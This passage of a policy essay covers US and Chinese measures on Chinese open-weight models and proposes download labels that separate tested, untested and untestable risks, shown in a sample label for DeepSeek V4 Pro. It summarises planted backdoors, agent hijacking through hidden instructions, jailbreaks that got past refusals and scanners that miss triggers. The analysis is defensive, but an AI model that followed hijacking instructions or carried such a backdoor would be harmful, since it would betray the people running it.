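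Two bills would go further. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026) describes a Senate proposal that would make the Pentagon stop using models from ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu, the developer of GLM-5.2. It would also restrict derivatives made by further training, compression, merging or distillation. The China FIREWALL Act, introduced by two House members on 1 October, would ban the whole federal government from using Chinese models or buying software that relies on them. Neither bill had become law by mid-October.

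The Senate proposal's rule on distillation would be hard to enforce. Investigators can't detect distillation by comparing weights, so they would need the developer's records, or enough similarity in the models' answers to make a convincing case.

### The July plans and the retreat

The release of Kimi K3 in July 2026 revived an argument inside the Trump administration about private companies using Chinese models. The Commerce Department had drafted rules against the models a year earlier, but advisers who wanted lighter regulation blocked them. According to The Decoder's *Trump administration reportedly builds a slow-motion ban on Chinese AI models*, which summarises reporting by Axios, officials had explored issuing security warnings, putting Chinese developers on a sanctions list, or making American companies that host Chinese models meet security requirements and accept liability for the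 models.

Making hosting companies liable could have worked almost like a ban on the largest models. Very few companies can afford the chips to run the full Kimi K3, so if the hosting companies stopped offering it, most of their customers would lose access. The rule would have made little difference to someone running a small Qwen model on a laptop.

Officials also discussed barring American cloud companies from doing business with the Chinese developers. They backed off after an outcry from Silicon Valley and turned to making American models more competitive, according to The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*, a summary of a New York Times investigation. OpenAI and Anthropic, which mostly sell access to closed models, had pushed for restrictions on national security grounds. Executives at Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and Meta worried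 that restrictions would lock in the two companies' lead. OpenAI told the Times that both open and closed models have a role, and Anthropic declined to comment.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, led the opposition. Nvidia also had money at stake, because it sells chips to people who run open-weight models and agreed in September to buy Hugging Face.

The options have since fared differently:

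- **Security warnings.** In September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA issued a joint advisory naming six Chinese developers. It accused them of distilling American models on an industrial scale, so it was mainly about copying rather than the danger to people who download the results.
- **Liability for hosts.** The administration does not appear to have issued any such order.
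- **Trade blacklisting.** A government committee approved DeepSeek in 2025 for the Entity List, the Commerce Department's trade blacklist, but the administration held back the listing. Aaj TV's *US delays blacklisting DeepSeek, over 100 Chinese firms* (2026) attributes the delay to its wish to avoid escalating tensions with Beijing.

Blacklisting a company would not necessarily stop people from using its models, because the Entity List restricts exports to listed firms and does not stop people from downloading their models. Zhipu is already on the list, and its models are still among the most capable available for download.

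The newest American measure targets future models. Since 19 November, a Commerce Department rule has covered certain overseas data centres that rent large amounts of advanced computing power to Chinese companies. Some operators need permission by 17 February 2027 to continue. A person quoted in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) said the gap between Moonshot's major releases could grow from about six months to more than a year if it loses all its overseas computing. The rule does not affect the safety of models that people already have.

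### The congressional inquiry

In April 2026 two committees of the House of Representatives began investigating why American companies use Chinese open-weight models. They questioned the delivery company DoorDash; Airbnb, which uses Qwen for customer service; and Anysphere, which built Cursor's Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5. The House Select Committee on China announced the two committees' joint report on 20 November in *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026).

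The main concern in the report is dependence on Chinese models. In the foreword, the chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and the China committee compare these models to telecoms equipment from Huawei and ZTE. American carriers bought the equipment because it was cheap, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. The chairmen argue that models are even harder to remove, because people can rename them and build them into other products.

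The comparison is also weaker because Beijing can't recall weights that a company has already downloaded. The company can keep using them indefinitely, and depends on China mainly for the next version. The chairmen do have some evidence that this dependence is a problem. New licences require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to China's best models.

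The report is weaker on hidden flaws. In *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*, Uren (2026) calls this part "a bit handwavy". The committees warn that ordinary tests may miss problems in Chinese models, but Uren says this is probably true of any AI system. The report also has a classified annex, so officials may know more than they have published, but outsiders can't assess that evidence and companies can't use it to decide which model to download.

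The foreword calls recent attacks on South Korean banks an "early warning". According to public reports, the attacker used a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. This shows how a criminal can misuse an open-weight model, but banning DeepSeek from their own computers would not have made the banks safer.

Some of the inquiry's most useful material covers ordinary precautions. DoorDash told the committees that it treats a model's outputs and proposed actions as untrusted, checks files against cryptographic hashes, allows only secure file formats and uses several overlapping safeguards. Treating every proposed action as untrusted helps even if the model's developer planted a backdoor.

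The committees made 12 recommendations. They want to ban Chinese models from federal systems, federal contract work and sensitive parts of critical infrastructure, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. They also propose component lists for AI products, systematic testing of Chinese models, and public support for American open-weight models, as outlined in Smalley's *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (2026). Component lists and testing would be worthwhile even if no Chinese model turns out to be poisoned.

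Political pressure may already be working without a new law. Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor* reports that Cursor told the committees it would explore phasing out Chinese models because of "geopolitical risk". But Cursor's new owner, SpaceX, develops the competing Grok models, so it also has a commercial reason to switch.

### Making companies disclose Chinese models

On 18 November 2026 Reuters reported that the Treasury Department and the White House science office had discussed making companies disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models. Officials hoped this would discourage use of the models without restrictions that might anger industry or Beijing. *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, the full story in Hindustan Times, says it was unclear whether the idea was gaining support or would become a formal rule. The administration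 does not appear to have published a proposal by early December.

Unlike most of the earlier measures, this one would apply to private companies that run the weights on American servers. Airbnb says it uses only a limited number of Chinese models, all through approved American providers that keep its data separate. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House China committee, welcomed the plan and argued that risks remain even when American companies run the models, which is true of a backdoor in the weights.

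If Airbnb said only that it uses Qwen, customers would learn little about those risks. They wouldn't know whether their messages go to China, which version of the model Airbnb runs, or what the model has permission to do.

### Warnings from Beijing

China's Ministry of State Security, which handles both foreign and domestic intelligence, has also warned people against using unofficial resellers to reach American models such as Anthropic's. TechRadar's *The great AI Irony* lists the dangers the ministry described: weak encryption, resellers that keep users' data or secretly substitute a different model, and possible backdoors for espionage. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab found that some of these services offer Claude for as little as a tenth of the official price.

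The ministry's concerns are reasonable, because a reseller can read everything that passes through its service and may lie about which model produced an answer. They resemble the Czech and Australian worries about DeepSeek's app. But the warning is about access to hosted models, so it isn't evidence about American open-weight models that people in China can download.

Beijing seems to worry mostly about China's own open-weight models. According to UDN's summary of a New York Times article, officials fear that hackers, fraudsters or terrorists could use them, or that users could get around their censorship. China's leader, Xi Jinping, has said that China supports open cooperation on AI but must have timely measures to prevent a loss of control. Matt Sheehan, a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment, expects the government to restrict models that could really carry out cyberattacks or make it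 easier to create dangerous viruses.

The Chinese government's fear of poisoned data also covers accurate answers, such as information about protests in China, so a Chinese warning about data poisoning may mean something quite different from an American one.

### National security or protection from competition?

Chinese officials and state media reject the American measures as protectionism. After the DHS order, the foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning accused Washington of stretching the idea of national security too far, according to TechRadar's *DeepSeek AI tools banned from US government agency systems*. A article in the state-run Global Times, *Reported US push to ban Chinese AI models reflects anxiety* (Zhang, 2026), quotes Chinese analysts who say a ban would be hard to enforce and would hurt American companies that benefit from the models. China has an obvious interest in making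 this argument, but some Americans make it too. Christopher Padilla, a former Commerce Department official, called the summer's dispute a "cage fight" over the industry's future, mostly about money and market power.

Dean Ball, a strategist at OpenAI, predicted that the government would rely on "fear, uncertainty, and doubt", creating "enough regulatory risk that every regulated enterprise backs off" without scaring the big cloud companies away from hosting Chinese models. Another source told Axios that the administration could focus on possible backdoors and security flaws instead of banning the models. A bill that Congress was advancing in September would also publicise the risks of Chinese open models while promoting American ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

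Supporters of restrictions reply that companies won't protect themselves. Mark Montgomery, a cybersecurity expert at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, told Smalley that businesses and utilities will "as always, ignore security and safety issues" to save money. DoorDash did take precautions, but it is a large company that knew Congress was watching, and a small firm may well download the cheapest model that works.

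A warning can be true even if the motive behind it is commercial. Chinese law gives the state real power over developers, and a government can't wait for proof of a backdoor before it decides what to run on its own systems. But the American bans in force name DeepSeek, which became famous first and whose app collected Americans' data. Those facts explain the bans better than anything researchers have found in the weights. In Booz Allen's tests, having a US government customer affected the security of Qwen3-Coder's code far more than the security of DeepSeek V4-Pro's.

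Governments could make their warnings more useful by naming the exact model and version and separating what they have measured from what they suspect. CAISI's finding that DeepSeek's agents were easier to hijack would be a much better basis for a warning than flaws in an iPhone app, because the finding also applies to downloaded copies.

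## What should a warning at download say, and would people heed it?

A warning on the download page would reach anyone who opens that page to choose a model, whereas a government ban reaches officials and a security company's rating reaches people who look it up. The warning's designer has to decide how much to leave out. A single grade takes a second to read but omits almost everything, and few people would read a full account of the tests.

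### Three designs and a hard case

A model may do very well on every published test and have a valid signature, but its developer may have disclosed almost nothing about the training data. The developer's government may also be hostile to the user's and able to demand the developer's help. An American company considering a leading Chinese model is in roughly this position, except that the model often has no signature.

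**A single grade** would probably be too kind to this model. Under the version 2 weights that Catteddu lists for RiskRubric, and assuming a simple average, a model with 0 for transparency and 95 for everything else would score:

*0.16 × 0 + 0.84 × 95 ≈ 80*

That is above the minimum of 75 that Hugging Face suggested for companies. The rater could instead fail every model with an unknown training history, but then most of the leading open-weight models would fail, and users couldn't tell the carefully tested ones from the rest.

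A grade can also hide missing results. EuroSafeAI's *AI Safety Alignment Certificate* (2026) gives DeepSeek V4 Flash, the smaller version of V4 Pro, an overall D and a score of "NaN / 100" (NaN means "not a number"). The certificate's three parts are graded A with 96 points, D with 48 points, and D with a score of "undefined". This looks like a software bug, but a reader who sees only the grades would think they all came from measured scores.

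Rating each risk separately works better. The model could be rated low risk for both tampering after release and hijacking. For backdoors planted by the developer, there would be no evidence for either "low" or "high", and "high" would amount to an accusation. The scheme therefore needs an "unknown" level that is as prominent as the others, because people may take a grey box to mean that nothing is wrong.

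**A plain statement of what was checked and by whom** is the most accurate warning for the hard case. It might read: "The developer signed these files. An outside laboratory tested the model for hijacking in October. Nobody outside the company has examined the training data." The reader can easily see what hasn't been checked. But the statement takes longer to read and gives the reader no advice on what to do.

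| Design | What the user sees in the hard case | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Single grade | A good grade, or the same fail as most other models | Hides the unknown training history or lets it outweigh everything |
| Separate levels | Several good levels and one "unknown" | People may overlook the "unknown" |
| Plain statement | What each tester did, and what nobody has done | Slow to read, with no advice |

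A warning that combines the last two seems best. It would list the risks separately, mark each one as tested, untested or untestable, name the tester, and end with a line of advice.

### A label for DeepSeek V4 Pro

The label first has to identify the model exactly. DeepSeek released a preview of V4 Pro in April 2026 and the official version, 0813, in August. According to NVIDIA, 0813 replaces the preview and adds a component that speeds up the model's output. The main outside tests came before August, so they cover the preview. Dates alone can also mislead. The technical documentation from DeepSeek (2026) is dated 27 April but marked as "updated" three days earlier. A real label should therefore include the checksum of every file.

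**DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813, official release of August 2026. Label dated 5 December 2026.**

| Entry | Status | Details |
|---|---|---|
| File integrity | Untested until download | Compare the checksums of your copy with DeepSeek's |
| Publisher identity | Untested | The files are in DeepSeek's Hugging Face account, but this label rests on no signature check |
| Known kinds of backdoor | Untested | No published scan of a model this large |
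| Absence of any backdoor | Untestable | No method can show this for a model of this kind |
| Resistance to manipulation | Untested | The US government's published hijacking results are for an older DeepSeek model |
| Potential for misuse | Tested on the April preview | Simple jailbreaks worked 98–100% of the time (FAR.AI, May 2026) |

*Advice: Don't give this model passwords. Limit its network access, and review its code before running it.*

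The misuse entry has the most evidence behind it. In *Security Stress Test*, FAR.AI reports that the preview refused every openly harmful request, but three simple attacks got around its refusals. One was a jailbreak posted online for the previous model, V3.2, which worked unchanged. FAR.AI tested the preview through DeepSeek's online service, but downloaded copies are no harder to misuse.

How much a criminal gains also depends on the model's ability. CAISI estimated that the preview could solve 32% of a set of difficult hacking challenges, compared with 71% for GPT-5.5.

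The manipulation entry is harder to fill in, because hijacking depends on the agent software as well as the model. Tencent (2026) used DeepSeek's own agent software to demonstrate a new test, which hides malicious instructions in text and files. The result of a test like this applies to that software and model together, so the label would have to name both. Results also go out of date. CAISI advises testers to keep adapting their attacks, because a system that resists known attacks may still be vulnerable to new ones.

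**"No backdoor found" must not read as "safe".** If someone ran Microsoft's scanner on V4 Pro and found nothing, the entry for known kinds of backdoor would change to "tested", but the entry below it would stay the same. Although anyone can confirm a trigger that the scanner finds, nobody can confirm from an unsuccessful search that a model has no backdoor. The scanner missed some backdoors even in its developers' own tests, and a state could make sure that its model passed before releasing it.

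DeepSeek's documentation doesn't help much either, since it describes the training data only as public information from the internet, licensed datasets, and questions and answers that its researchers prepared. The label could read "Microsoft's scanner found no trigger in December 2026; it can miss some kinds", without a green tick. Even a model with no backdoor could be easy to hijack.

### What people do when a browser warns them

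The best evidence about warnings comes from web browsers. Akhawe and Felt (2013), in *Alice in Warningland*, recorded what people did after more than 25 million warnings in Firefox and Chrome. This is how often they ignored the warning and carried on:

| Warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| The site may install malware | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| The site may be a fake that steals passwords | 9.1% | 18.0% |
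| The browser can't verify the connection | 33.0% | 70.2% |

Most people obeyed the warnings about malicious sites, contrary to a common belief among security experts that users ignore warnings. False alarms probably explain much of the difference between the rows. Both browsers used a list of malicious sites that was almost never wrong, whereas a harmless mistake in a website's settings can trigger a connection warning. Backdoor warnings would be more like the connection warnings, because most would be false on a hub where poisoned models are rare.

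People who download models tend to be technical, and technical people may be more likely to ignore warnings. In Firefox, Linux users ignored 18.2% of malware warnings and Windows users 7.1%. But in Chrome, Windows users ignored more than Linux users did, so technical skill can't fully explain the difference. The closest comparison to a warning on a model download is Internet Explorer's warning about malicious programs, which people ignored less than 5% of the time, according to a Microsoft employee cited by Akhawe and Felt.

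A warning's design also affects whether people heed it. *Improving SSL Warnings*, by Felt, Ainslie and colleagues, describes how Google redesigned Chrome's connection warning. Google removed the jargon, made the safe choice a bright blue button and hid the unsafe one behind a link marked "Advanced". After the release, the share of warnings that people obeyed rose from 37% to 62%. But in more than 7,500 survey responses, people showed a poor understanding of the danger with both the old and new wording.

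A clear recommendation can therefore work even when people don't understand the explanation, which is a good reason to put advice on the label. Advice is harder to write for models than for websites, because someone who sees a browser warning can usually leave the site, but a company that needs a model has to run one. Advice about what the model can safely be used for will often be more useful than "do not download".

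### Warnings wear out

People stop noticing warnings they see often. In a field experiment, 102 students downloaded and ranked apps from what they believed was an independent app store. They were told to reject any app that asked for one of four dangerous permissions, such as charging their credit card. At first they rejected 87% of these apps. After three weeks of fewer than five warnings a day, students who always saw the same warning design rejected only 55%, while those who saw changing designs rejected 76%.

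Three experiments in *The Fog of Warnings* show that people who get used to ordinary notifications also pay less attention to security warnings, although making the warnings look or work differently helps.

Google now tries to keep Chrome's warnings rare. *HTTPS by default* (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, 2025) reports on a trial of warnings about unencrypted public websites. The typical user saw fewer than one a week, partly because Chrome doesn't repeat the warning for sites a person visits regularly. A model hub could likewise show the label on every page but interrupt a download only for strong evidence, such as malware or a trigger that several testers have reproduced.

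### Labels on devices and apps

Experiments with connected devices, such as smart speakers and cameras, suggest that people consider security labels when choosing a product. In *The impact of IoT security labelling on consumer product choice*, Johnson, Blythe and colleagues (2020) compared seals of approval, labels with detailed information, and grades. People were more likely to choose a device with a label than one without, unless the label implied weak security. With two of the labels, they would pay as much for security as for better functions.

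Other studies point the same way:

- Duke Today's *Smart Devices* (2023) describes an online experiment with 180 American consumers. They made choices such as $15 off a smart speaker with automatic security updates or $35 off one without updates. People were willing to pay up to 50% more for devices with reassuring labels.
- In *Security Update Labels* (2019), a study with more than 1,400 participants, the date until which the manufacturer guaranteed updates accounted for 8% to 35% of the choice between products.
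- In the Behavioural Economics Team of the Australian Government's *Stay Smart*, a shield with a grade changed people's choices the most, but they better understood labels that gave an expiry date.

The Australian result matters for model labels because the most persuasive design was not the one people understood best. A persuasive grade that ignores backdoors could do more harm than a dull statement that mentions them. Participants in the study by Johnson and colleagues said that labels would not give them a false sense of security, but people may not be good judges of that. Also, nobody can promise that a model has no backdoor, whereas a manufacturer can promise updates until 2030 and keep that promise.

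These experiments also assumed that the labels were true. Labels can be wrong when developers fill them in themselves and nobody checks them, as with privacy labels in app stores. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Lalaine*, ran 5,102 iPhone apps and compared the data they sent with their privacy labels. The labels of 3,423 apps (67%) broke Apple's rules, mostly by leaving something out. The researchers had picked apps likely to have problems, so the share among all apps is probably lower.

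Not all of these developers were lying. Many apps contain other companies' code for advertising or measuring how people use the app, and the developer is responsible for declaring what that code collects. Xiao and colleagues checked 18 of those companies' guides to filling in the label and found that 14 were wrong, incomplete or vague. A company that builds its product on somebody else's model would have the same difficulty.

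Google's labels have similar problems. In *PrivPRISM*, Silva, Denipitiyage and colleagues (2026) found that the labels of popular mobile games covered only 36.4% of the sensitive data that the games' code might access, while the games' privacy policies covered 66.8%. Code that could access someone's location doesn't always do so, but the labels omitted a lot that the same developers had disclosed in their policies.

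Khatun and Bello (2026), in *Disclosure Divergence*, compared the labels and privacy policies of 6,051 Android apps and found at least one mismatch in over 90% of them. This figure sounds worse than it is. They made 28 comparisons for each app, using a language model that sometimes misread the policies. If it were wrong just 5% of the time, and its mistakes were independent, the share of perfectly consistent apps that appeared to have a mismatch would be:

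*1 − 0.95²⁸ ≈ 76%*

Their other main result, that about a third of individual disclosures disagreed, is harder to explain as software error.

Official status does not guarantee accuracy. In *Enabling Multilingual Privacy Policy Audits* (2026), a study of Spanish apps, 79.7% of public-sector apps had a mismatch, compared with 68.3% of popular commercial ones. Labels also go out of date. *Longitudinal Analysis of Privacy Labels in the Apple App Store* (2022) tracked 1.6 million apps for over a year and found that nearly all those with labels left them unchanged. A model label should therefore name an outside tester for each result and have an expiry date.

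### When nobody is looking at the page

Many downloads happen without anyone reading the model's web page. For example, DeepSeek's Hugging Face page for V4 Pro includes a command that downloads the weights and starts serving the model, given only the model's name. A company can put that command in a script that runs whenever it starts a new server. The script will download whatever is at that address, even if the web page displays a warning.

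The label therefore also has to exist as a file that software can read, and the software must be able to refuse the model. This could work as follows:

1. The company writes a policy for each use. For an agent that reads email, for example, it could require a verified publisher and a hijacking test from the past six months.
2. The software asks the hub for the label before it downloads the weights.
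3. It checks the signatures on the label, and later checks that the files match the listed checksums.
4. It compares each entry with the policy and treats a missing entry as "untested", never as a pass.
5. If the model doesn't meet the policy, the software stops and tells a named person why.

Some failures should be impossible to override. Akhawe and Felt explain that browsers show an error page the user can't get past when an attack is certain, but let the user decide when the warning might be wrong. For models, a mismatched checksum or a confirmed trigger should stop the download with no option to continue. An untested entry should stop it only if company policy requires it.

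Exceptions shouldn't be part of the download command, because people copy commands without checking every option. FriendliAI, a hosting company, reproduces launch instructions for 0813 that include the "trust-remote-code" option. Anyone who pastes them allows the repository's code to run, perhaps without knowing it. If an "ignore warnings" option existed, it would soon turn up in pasted commands too. Companies would be safer keeping exceptions in a settings file that only their security staff can change.

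Stopping downloads also does nothing about copies people already have. If researchers find a backdoor in March, a company that downloaded the model in January needs to hear about it, so its software should check for a new label every time it loads the model. If a warning automatically stops the model from loading, whoever issues the labels could shut down thousands of products at once with one false or malicious update. Companies may prefer an alarm to an automatic shutdown for systems they need to keep running.

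### Which results should a derivative inherit?

On 27 August 2026 Nvidia published a compressed copy of the August release. The copy's page, *DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813-NVFP4* (2026), refers readers to the original model card. Another account, unsloth, offers its own copy on a page that repeats DeepSeek's description of the release. A user could easily assume that tests of the original also apply to these copies.

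A sensible rule would be for derivatives to inherit a model's bad findings but not its good ones. If someone has found a backdoor in the original, a derivative probably has it too, so the warning should stay until a test shows otherwise. A good finding may no longer hold, because whoever made the derivative could have added something harmful.

| What someone did to the model | Bad findings | Good test results |
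|---|---|---|
| Copied it exactly, with the same checksums | Carry over | Carry over, but the uploader's identity needs its own check |
| Compressed it | Carry over | Lapse, unless the hub can repeat the compression and get the same file |
| Trained it further | Carry over | Lapse |
| Merged it with another model | Carry over from both | Lapse |
| Trained a different model on its answers | Appear as a caution to check | Never applied |

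The rule may seem unfair to someone who downloads a flawed model and fixes it. That person should be able to clear the finding, but only if someone else who knows the original trigger tests the repaired model. Otherwise a publisher could remove the warning just by announcing a repair.

Retesting every derivative would be impossible, since there are tens of thousands of compressed copies of Qwen models alone. The hub could avoid much of the retesting by compressing popular models itself from the developer's files and signing the results. Users would then know that nobody had changed the weights in any other way, though compression can still change how a model behaves.

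Publishers can also hide where a model came from. A hub could compare a new upload's weights with those of well-known models and add any undisclosed parent model to the label. This check would identify most retrained and merged models, but not distilled ones.

For the misuse entry, testers should measure what the model can do without its refusals, because people can easily remove them. The entry would then stay accurate after someone removed the refusals, though further training in hacking or biology could still make it out of date.

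### Should the label show the country of origin?

The best argument for showing the developer's country is that no test can replace that information. A scan of the weights can't reveal whether a government can force a developer to cooperate in secret, because that depends on the country's law and politics. In the hard case, the country is the main reason for concern, so a label that omitted it would mislead users such as defence contractors, who would certainly want to know.

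The argument against a country warning is that a model's country of origin doesn't show how the model behaved in tests. RiskRubric dropped its reputation score to keep the vendor's record separate from the model's behaviour, and a country warning would mix the two again, more crudely. It would mark every Chinese model the same way, even though Booz Allen found large differences between them. It could also make people trust American models too much.

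A warning about China would also appear on more than half of all downloads of prominent language models, by Lambert and Brand's count, so users would soon stop noticing it. Suppose, using invented figures, that a hostile government makes a planted backdoor ten times as likely, raising the chance from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000. That increase could matter a lot to an army, but 999 out of 1,000 warnings would be about models with no backdoor.

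A mark based on the publisher's address could also mislead users in practice, because it would show "Japan" for Rakuten's model, which is built on DeepSeek V3.

MacCarthy (2026), who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, argues in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* that the United States should apply the same safety requirements to every model on its market, whether open or closed, foreign or domestic. This would treat Chinese and American developers equally, but a safety review may not find a backdoor, so it can't fully replace information about who has power over the developer.

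On balance, the label should state every model's country of origin, including for American models, but leave it out of any score. If a model was built on another, the label should also name that other model's country. A ministry could then set its software to refuse models from certain countries, while a student who wants help with an essay could ignore the entry.

### Who should issue the label?

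Developers know their models best but have little reason to publish bad news about them. *Responsible AI in the OSS*, by Chakraborti, Prestoza and colleagues, examined 456,545 ready-to-use models on Hugging Face in 2024. Developers had documented test results for 15.9% of them and risks for only 2.2%. Among 789 models on the site's main leaderboard, those with higher scores were less likely to have documented risks. Developers also accept little responsibility for errors. DeepSeek, for example, releases V4 Pro under the MIT licence, which disclaims all liability.

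A hub is best placed to deliver a warning because it controls the page and the download. But it earns nothing from warnings that drive away its most popular publishers. Nvidia, Hugging Face's future owner, publishes its own models and sells the chips that people use to run other publishers' models.

Independent testers have the skills to rate models, but many of them sell security products, and a developer who pays for a test can choose the most lenient tester. Governments have secret intelligence and can force companies to cooperate, but they also have reasons to hurt rivals and protect industries, and they would not disclose a backdoor they had planted themselves. MacCarthy reports that the Trump administration's voluntary safety reviews apparently leave out open-weight models, partly because of a campaign led by Nvidia and a new industry association.

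| Issuer | What it knows best | What could bias it | What it risks if it is wrong | How someone could game it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Training data and internal tests | Wants people to use the model | Reputation, but little legal liability under common licences | Publish only the good results |
| Hub | Files, accounts and download history | Wants to keep popular publishers | Users' trust, and complaints from publishers it wrongly accuses | Fake popularity, or upload a clean version first and swap it later |
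| Independent tester | Results of its own tests | Wants customers | Its reputation, and perhaps a lawsuit | Train the model to pass the known tests, or pick a lenient tester |
| Government | Intelligence about states and attackers | Politics and trade | Diplomatic and political trouble, but rarely damages | Lobby for exemptions or for warnings about competitors |

No single party should write the whole label. The developer could sign the entry on training data, the hub could confirm the files and the account, and testers could sign their own results. Governments could add findings if they publish enough evidence for others to check. Software would then show who issued each entry, and a company could decide which issuers to trust.

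The hub could make this harder to game by charging large developers a fee and assigning testers at random, so that developers couldn't choose their own. Testers should also download the model from an ordinary account, without telling the developer, so that they get the same files as everyone else.

The law could make each issuer liable for false statements about what it did, but not for everything the model later does. A laboratory would have to pay for the damage if it claimed to have run a test it never ran, but it would not be liable for honestly reporting that it found no trigger, even if someone found one five years later. Without that protection, few testers would sign an entry about backdoors.
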